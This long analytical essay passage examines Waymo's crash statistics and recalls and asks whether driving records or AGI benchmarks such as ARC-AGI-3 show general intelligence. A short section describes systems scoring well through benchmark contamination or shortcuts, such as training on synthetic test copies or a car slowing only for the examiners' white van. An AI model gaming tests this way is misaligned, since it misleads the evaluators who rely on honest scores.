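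So luck can't explain the difference in serious crashes, but the interval doesn't account for a faulty baseline or missing cases. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. In an earlier edition of the hub, with data to December 2025, Waymo claimed 92% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 35, which also implies a total of three. The next 100 million miles therefore seem to have added none. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of no new serious crashes would have been about one in six, but late police reports could also explain why none appear.

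Fatal crashes are rarer still. Suppose Waymo's cars had driven all 271.3 million miles without one. If the true average for that distance were three, the chance of seeing none would still be e^(−3), or about 5%. This gives the "rule of three", by which we can be 95% confident after N miles without an event that the rate is below 3/N. Here the limit would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so even this record would not show that the rate was close to zero.

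Waymo's crash record includes at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was fatally struck by another car, whose driver fled. The statistics include crashes like this regardless of who caused them.

As a rough human comparison, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo had been in one, the upper end of the interval would be just under 2.1 per 100 million, slightly below the human rate. If it had been in two, the upper end would be about 2.7, and we could no longer rule out that Waymo was worse. One more fatal crash could change the conclusion, even if another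 motorist caused it by hitting a stationary taxi. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to show a significant difference in deaths.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Estimating its death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of n events is about 1.96/√n. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

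*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before the public used it. Their argument is weaker for injuries, which happen often enough to measure, and for very large differences in safety, which show up in smaller samples.

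### Night driving, empty cars and new software

The hub does not adjust for the time of day, which probably puts Waymo at a disadvantage. In *Not All Miles are Equal*, Waymo reports that its fleet does proportionally four times as much driving overnight as people do. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to about six times at weekends.

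In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo's researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use hourly traffic data to build a human baseline for the places and hours in which Waymo's cars drive. They calculate that human drivers with Waymo's schedule would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall human population. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this baseline over 127 million miles, with an interval from 77% to 88%, so night driving doesn't account for their advantage.

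Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided in this comparison, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. People are more likely to be drunk or exhausted at those hours, so part of the advantage probably comes from software not getting drunk or tired, rather than from better reasoning.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures more seriously. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, but the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people in the Waymo car.

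*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from every operator to estimate how much empty cars affect the injury figures. Among crashes serious enough to involve a significant injury, a tow or an airbag, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% for driverless cars. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so they account for about 42% of the gap. These percentages don't measure how often cars crash, only how often a crash injures someone.

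Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. The IIHS figure of 68% also includes crashes where nobody was hurt. So empty cars make the injury record look somewhat better than it should, but they can't account for most of the difference.

Software updates raise another problem, because many versions of the driving system drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools them to get enough crashes for its statistics, and points out that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown quickly. Subtracting the December 2025 totals from the June 2026 totals gives a rate of roughly 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for the first half of 2026, close to the pooled rate, so there is no sign that an older, safer version is lowering the average.

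But the average doesn't show how safe the next version will be. In early 2026, the fleet drove nearly 17 million miles a month and could expect about 11 injury crashes in that distance. A release that was 50% more dangerous would produce about 17 crashes, a number that chance could produce even if the software hadn't changed. Waymo also tests each release before using it, and those tests matter more for a new release than the historical record does.

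### What the cars do better

The hub divides injury crashes by type. It gives the number Waymo's cars were in and the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. These are the largest categories for which it reports a significant reduction:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from humans | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
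| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The reduction of 841 injury crashes includes 389 at intersections. A car can avoid many intersection crashes by never running a red light and by waiting for a large gap before it turns. This consistency was enough in more than half of the simulated cases from Chandler. Other cases require more, such as noticing that an approaching driver isn't going to stop. The crash counts don't show how many crashes of each kind were avoided.

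Jang found a similar pattern across operators. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. However, a language model classified the crashes from written descriptions, and Jang could not directly check its accuracy on this type. The finding about single-vehicle crashes is firmer. The ability behind it may also be simple, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and has no driver to fall asleep will seldom run off the road.

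Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. This seems to be mainly because other drivers run into Waymo's cars. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, while other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The 40% reduction could be due to chance. Even perfect judgement couldn't prevent every crash in which an inattentive driver hits a car waiting at a light.

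Waymo's results for cyclists look less certain than those for intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had slightly more cyclist crashes per mile than human drivers, but they counted only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later record includes more crashes and shows a clear reduction, but it uses its own baseline.

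Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing new, expensively equipped cars with an older average fleet mainly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims help test this objection. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven vehicles. Compared only with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

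Newer cars therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage. Also, emergency braking helps mostly in rear-end crashes, while Waymo's biggest gain is at intersections. But distracted people drive new cars too, so the insurance study doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain against attentive drivers in the same vehicles.

### Other companies

Nobody can make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles. Ten crashes could be an excellent or a terrible record depending on the distance driven. California requires driverless-taxi companies to submit operating data, but *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) describes the public versions as highly redacted. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the reporting system "isn't good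 enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

The best public comparison of Waymo with another company is old. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the early crash rates of Waymo's and Cruise's Level 4 taxis in San Francisco, when Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Waymo's rate was below the human baseline and Cruise's was significantly above it. A good record for one driving system therefore doesn't establish that others are safe, even at the same level of automation and in the same city.

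At the human crash rate in Waymo's Austin baseline, drivers would have been in about three injury crashes over Tesla's first million or so unsupervised miles. If Tesla's cars had been in none, the rule of three would only show with 95% confidence that their rate was below about three per million miles, which is close to the human rate. A million miles is far too few to compare serious crashes, since the same baseline predicts only 0.17 serious crashes over that distance.

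Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every operator. In severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. The ratio was similar without Waymo, the largest operator, but so few crashes remained that its uncertainty interval ran from zero to almost one for every two. A company could have this ratio and still crash often, because the ratio compares types of crashes and doesn't measure how many there are per mile.

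### Why a low crash rate doesn't show general cognition

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its service has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in its five areas. The service is therefore superhuman compared with the average driver, but not necessarily compared with a careful one. A driving record is not evidence of ability at other tasks.

A low crash rate is weak evidence of how well the system copes with unfamiliar situations. Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenges people face in a lifetime of driving. This is persuasive for common dangers that the fleet meets regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much less so for rare ones.

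Suppose a type of event happens once in 10 million miles, and the cars have an injury crash every time because they can't handle it. Over 271.3 million miles, that would add about 27 crashes to the 182. The reduction relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to about 80%, so researchers looking only at the total would have no reason to suspect the problem.

If the cars stopped safely in response to the same event, there might be no crashes. Phil Koopman, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related criticism in Infobae, saying that safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down unusual cases and traffic jams. Crash statistics don't count a taxi that blocks a street for an hour because it can't interpret a hand signal.

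The crash rate also reflects any help the cars got from remote staff. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The data don't show how many of these stops involved a difficult scene, or what the cars would have done without a response.

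## What do failures in unusual situations show about what the system understands?

When a US carmaker decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA describing the fault and the remedy. For driverless taxis, the remedy is usually a software update, and the cars often stay in service. Many of these reports concern incidents without a crash, so they can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in crash rates.

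A car that drives into a closed lane may have failed to detect the cones or relied on an out-of-date map. Or its designers may have ranked some other rule above staying out of closed lanes. The failure is good evidence that the system doesn't understand lane closures only if we can rule out such explanations. The companies write the reports on these failures, so the causes given are their own diagnoses.

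### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop arm, because children may be about to cross. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video in September 2025 of a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus. When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it said the car had stopped at first. The car then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm.

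Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software had one rule to stop for school buses and another to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved to clear the way.

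The cars had detected the bus and responded to it in these cases, so poor perception is an unlikely explanation. They seem not to have understood what the rule is for. A person who knows that the bus is waiting for children wouldn't think she was holding it up. But the older software didn't make this mistake, and Waymo doesn't suggest that it understood any more about children. The cars could behave correctly without understanding the rule's purpose, as long as no other part of the software interfered.

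Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that they were now better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). But the Austin school district listed at least five violations after Waymo told it about a fix (BGR, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*).

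A later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, describes what followed. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

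In this incident, a person made the decisive mistake. The car still showed a weakness, since a competent driver wouldn't need to ask whether the flashing lights in front of her were on. But the software had stopped the car and sent the right query, so the incident is poor evidence that the software had no rule for school buses.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the 2025 remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That suggests improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and schools were closed for part of this period. In autumn 2025, Waymo knew of only 12 citations connected with the fault, although Austin alone had listed 19 violations. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked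 at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, but the filing doesn't give the figures.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. A year later the state barred its driverless cars from them. These are the main incidents that led to the ban:

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | A car passed ramp-closure signs and entered a construction zone |
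| 19 April | Phoenix | Five more incidents of the same kind |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | Near Burlingame | Three cars entered a construction closure |
| 6 November | San Francisco | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic |

Elliot Slade was a passenger during one of the May incidents. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he says the car sped up despite construction signs and lights, and that police chased it. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

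Driving safely around a construction zone can require applying a familiar rule to an unfamiliar layout. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars failed to recognise the construction zones "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which leaves the cause uncertain. These faults need different repairs, since a car could recognise a closure and still swerve into it to avoid something else. Mapping may have contributed in Phoenix, because road crews had planned those closures in advance and Waymo could have told its cars about them.

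Other recalls show that detecting a hazard doesn't guarantee the right response. In May 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. Two years earlier, a Waymo car hit a telephone pole at 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The software had given the pole a low damage score, according to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*. Someone watching either car might have assumed that it hadn't detected the hazard.

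The June remedy for construction zones addressed all the suspected causes. It improved recognition, raised the priority of avoiding closures, slowed cars that might be in a construction zone and supplied better information about planned work. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news report that summarises the later filings, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

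California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The department noted that the new incidents had followed corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on the remedy and said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

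The incident on 6 November involved a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them. There were no cones or closed lanes to recognise. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer weaving across the road with lights on probably didn't want him to pass. He needed no correction because he could use what he already knew about police.

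The Waymo car may have mistaken the patrol cars for ordinary slow traffic, or recognised them as police without inferring what the officers wanted. Waymo's June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when the software detected a possible construction zone. If that condition still applied in November, the improvement wouldn't have helped on an open freeway. A driver who understood why she should stay behind a police car would do so whether or not she was in a construction zone.

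People also enter closed roads. In April 2024, a Waymo car pulled into a coned-off area by a San Francisco freeway ramp, and both human drivers and other Waymo cars followed it in, a company spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard (*Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp*, 2024). The people may have assumed that the car in front had information they lacked. A single such mistake doesn't show that a driver, human or machine, has no concept of a closed road.

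### When the officer disappears from view

According to AutoSpies, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection on 8 May 2026 signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and recalled the fleet for this fault on the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes.

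Remembering the officer and remembering her instruction are different abilities, so the failure doesn't by itself show that the car lacked object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight, which human infants acquire early in life. The software might have kept an estimate of where she was standing but dropped the instruction once her hand was out of view. Engineers might even have chosen a short time limit for hand signals so that a car wouldn't wait forever for an officer who had walked away.

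Choosing such a limit is difficult without some understanding of the situation. A person who loses sight of the officer behind a lorry knows the lorry will soon pass and waits to look again, but stops waiting if the officer has driven off. A fixed limit of five seconds would be too short if a long queue of traffic hid the officer, and a limit of a minute would hold everyone up after she had left.

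The collision also involved a hidden object. A large obstruction blocked the car's view, and a careful driver might have guessed that something could come out from behind it. If the software treated hidden objects as absent in both cases, that would be stronger evidence of a general weakness, but the reports of the filing don't provide enough detail to tell. To find out, testers would have to hide the officer for different lengths of time and see when the car moved, as in direct tests of object permanence.

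### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo's comparison of its car with an attentive human driver in the Santa Monica collision of January 2026 covers only the braking. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the moments before the collision. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned into a side street where oncoming traffic was queuing. A nine-year-old got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran across the street between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it.

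The car's speed of 17 mph was legal because the limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph stretch had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators mention other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. They ask whether the car used "appropriate caution", which concerns how it drove before the child appeared.

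We can estimate how much difference a little more caution would have made. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6, as Waymo says its car did, therefore takes as much road as stopping completely from:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had been going 15 mph and had braked just as hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching the child. The calculation is approximate because a slower car would also have arrived later, when she was further across. A person with the slower reactions in Waymo's model would have needed a lower speed than the car to stop in time.

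The relevant ability is anticipating a child who is not yet visible. The car's software may not have predicted that a child could run out, or it may have predicted this and still treated 17 mph as an acceptable speed. The second would be a design choice about how much delay is worth accepting. The speed is also ambiguous, because a car that has just turned a corner may be driving slowly as a precaution or may still be accelerating.

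Nobody has published how fast human drivers were passing the school that morning, and the NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause. Many people would probably have driven at 17 mph or more in a 25 mph zone. If so, the car behaved like an ordinary driver with faster reactions, which would not meet the stricter standard of a careful and competent driver.

### Dead traffic lights

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put many traffic lights out of action, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treated dead lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. By this account, the stoppages don't show that the software had no idea what to do at a dead traffic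 light.

On this account, the cars could apply the rule but stalled mainly because they were waiting for permission, under a cautious policy that worked when requests were rare.

A person who had passed several dark junctions and unlit shops would realise that the power was out and expect the next lights to be dead too, so she would have no reason to check each one with somebody else. The cars apparently didn't make this inference. Waymo said it would give them information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should solve the practical problem, but the company would then be supplying the conclusion that a person would have reached from the dark street.

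### Remote assistance

The January bus incident and the power cut both depended on remote assistance. The SAE standard, as the NTSB summarises it, defines this as information or advice that a distant person gives to a driverless vehicle; the person doesn't steer or brake. In Austin the worker answered a yes-or-no question. After the Santa Monica collision, another worker in Novi called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. If advice isn't enough, Waymo can send people to the scene, as it did when six of its cars were stuck at the freeway ramp in 2024.

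The stops for remote assistance that Hubbard counted in California amount to about 1,760 a day, or one every 49 seconds across the fleet. Brooks's claim of help every couple of minutes therefore sounds plausible if he meant a whole fleet. But an individual car travels 200 miles between stops, which takes more than 13 hours at an average of 15 mph, or most of a working day for a taxi.

A car might send a request so that a person can confirm what the software has already worked out, or because the software has no usable interpretation of the scene. Outsiders could tell these cases apart only if Waymo published what the requests contained, how often the staff disagreed with the software and how often the staff were wrong.

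Advice from staff, good or bad, counts towards the service's performance, not the car's competence. That competence does include detecting when the car needs help and planning a path once it has an answer.

It is getting harder to distinguish what the car does from what the staff do. Waymo's June remedy for construction zones made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered one. If those cars had then got out of trouble more easily, outsiders couldn't have told how much was due to better software and how much to more human help.

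### One correction or many?

People often argue that repeated failures after corrections suggest that a system is not a general learner. A competent adult who is told not to drive into a lane closed for construction will also avoid one that the police have closed after a crash. But if engineers patch a system by adding a rule for the situation in which it failed, it will fail again when the situation changes slightly.

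The freeway record fits this argument fairly well. Waymo tried to correct how its cars respond to closed ramps in April and to construction zones in June, but the cars entered more closed lanes in the autumn. The school-bus record fits less well. Violations continued after the fix, but the one in January involved a wrong answer from a person, so at least that one was not the same fault in a new form. The fix for hand signals is too recent to judge.

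Some older faults provide little evidence either way. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 because of collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles, a year after its recall over the telephone pole. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*, the 16 collisions happened between 2022 and 2024, so many of them may have happened before Waymo corrected the software after the pole crash. Any that did can't show that the correction failed to generalise, although the later recall looks like the same weakness returning in a new form.

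A fleet also drives far more than a person, which the argument doesn't account for. Suppose that even after a correction, a driver wrongly enters one in every thousand closed lanes she meets, and she meets 20 a year. She will make the mistake about once in 50 years, so she will seem to have learned from a single correction. A fleet with the same error rate that meets 10,000 closed lanes in a few months will make the mistake about ten times. Waymo's eleven incidents from October to 9 November therefore prove little unless we know how many closures the cars met. Depending on that number, the system could be worse than a person, as good or better.

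Another problem with comparing violations is that people often break rules they understand. Most of the five other drivers who passed the Austin bus probably knew the law and were impatient or not paying attention. A driving system doesn't get impatient, so it may understand the rule less well than people do even if it breaks it less often. Its violations are more informative when they show a confusion people seldom have, such as moving off to get out of the way of a bus that is waiting for children.

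The timing of the freeway incidents is more informative than their number. Five happened on one day in April, and seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May. A car can't warn the others about a mistake its software hasn't detected, so identical cars may repeat it until a person notices. Human drivers can also follow one another into a closure, as they did in 2024, but one of them is more likely to see the workers and realise the mistake.

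Hogan expects engineers to solve such problems "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience, but this comparison gives the cars too much credit. In each of these recalls, people at Waymo found the fault, decided what had caused it and wrote or tested new software. A novice driver stopped by the police has to work out for herself what she did wrong and which other situations the lesson applies to. If the next update keeps Waymo's cars out of every closed lane, it will show that Waymo's engineers, rather than the cars, generalised well from the eleven incidents.

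## Can tests of general intelligence be applied to a driving controller?

A driving controller can't read the questions on an IQ test or write the answers, so we would learn little from its score. Burden makes the same point about dogs, which would score zero on a test written for people despite clearly having some intelligence. To find out whether a controller has abilities that its driving record doesn't show, examiners need tests it can take. They also need reason to believe that a good score means the same thing for a machine as for a person.

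### When a good score means less in a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. One way to check this is to see whether its scores predict anything. Universities use exam marks because they expect students with high marks to do well later. But experience with students doesn't show that a machine's marks on the same exams would predict anything about the machine.

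Training on a test's material can break the connection between a high score and general intelligence. Chollet's ARC puzzles, which test learning rather than knowledge, are grids of coloured squares, and the software receives each colour as a number. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, examined Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had neither explained the code nor mentioned ARC. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the model's training included plenty of ARC material.

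It doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers to the official test, which the foundation keeps private. But a developer doesn't need those answers. It can have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, little in the real test is new to the model. A car company could train a driving controller the same way on simulated copies of a test track.

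A machine can also pass a test by using a shortcut. If the examiners always hide their dummy pedestrian behind a white van, a car could pass by slowing down for white vans. People use shortcuts too, but examiners can anticipate those more easily.

Even if a machine passes a test fairly, the result may justify fewer conclusions than it would for a person, because a machine's abilities may not go together as a person's do. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, which would be a very strange combination in a person.

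### Scoring what each task demands

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his collaborators try to measure a system's abilities directly instead of averaging its test scores, because an average depends on the questions as much as on the system. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but we can't predict from that score which questions it would get wrong, even if we know that one is very easy and another very hard.

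*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or above.

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To answer that Sally will look for the marble in the basket, a child has to distinguish what Sally believes from what is true. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the task might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

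The researchers then run a system on many rated questions, plot how its success changes with the level of demand, and estimate its ability on each scale. In their simplest illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's second ability is too low for the task, so we can predict that it will fail and explain why, which we couldn't do from an average mark.

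The two extra scales, for unfamiliarity and length, help separate ability from other influences on the score. Suppose a system gets 95% of simple additions right. If one question contains ten additions and the system must get them all right, its success rate falls to about 60% (0.95^10), although the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou and colleagues also record how easily someone could guess each answer.

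The ADeLe battery contains 16,108 questions rated on the scales, and 15 language models were tested on it. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reasoned step by step did better at logic and at understanding other minds. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. An equivalent for cars might warn that a planned route demands more than the controller can handle.

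ADeLe's method could be adapted for cars, but the test itself can't be used on one because its questions are text and its scales don't cover reacting in time. Examiners could rate a junction by how long the driver must remember something, how many people's intentions matter and how unusual the layout is. They could then report, for example, the longest delay over which a controller reliably remembers an instruction.

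### Ten faculties and no results yet

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing a system on ten faculties. The first eight are basic faculties, which the last two combine. The driving examples here are illustrations.

| Faculty | What it covers | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Getting information from the senses | Picking out a cyclist in heavy rain |
| Generation | Producing speech, text or movement | Steering smoothly round a bend |
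| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a billboard but noticing a ball |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Working out what a new sign means |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering that a street was a dead end |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Inferring a detour from two closed roads |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | Realising that a scene makes no sense |
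| Executive functions | Planning, restraint and flexibility | Waiting at a green light because the junction is full |
| Problem solving | Overcoming obstacles | Finding a way out of a blocked street |
| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to people | Judging whether someone wants to cross |

This list includes the control of movement, as part of generation, while the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use do not, so a good driving controller would get some credit for steering. The framework treats speed separately because a fast response may come from better hardware rather than better thought. Self-driving cars are nevertheless its example of a case where a correct answer is useless if it comes too late.

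In the evaluation, examiners first give the system a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, vary the format and difficulty, and have outsiders check the tasks and results. Next, they give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. These people must have the same instructions, tools and way of answering as the machine. Finally, the examiners draw up a profile showing what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty.

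Under the framework, a system below the median person in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does in the rest. Even a perfect profile isn't conclusive, because no practical sample of people covers everything humans can do.

So far this is a plan for measuring systems, and the paper's three profiles are all of hypothetical ones. The paper says that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the good tests in other areas are public. In March 2026, Google DeepMind opened a $200,000 contest for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. The version of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* for general readers gave June as the date for the contest results. Better tests would be only the first step towards a profile.

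The framework also calls for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the parts. The paper acknowledges that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The same problem arises if a car can telephone remote staff during a test of social understanding.

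### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys or select a square. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go", so the games require only basic notions such as objects, simple geometry and gravity.

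ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as demonstrations and keeps the other 110 for scoring. It deliberately made the scoring games harder and different in kind, so developers gain less from training on the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions and the system needs 20, the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, and squaring it gives a level score of 25%. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1/15 to 5/15 in a five-level game. A system that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

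ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person may not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum under one set of conditions.

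### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model each new screen, controls how much of the history the model can see, and turns the model's reply into a move. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

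ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results for several settings of how much the model reasons. These are three of them:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

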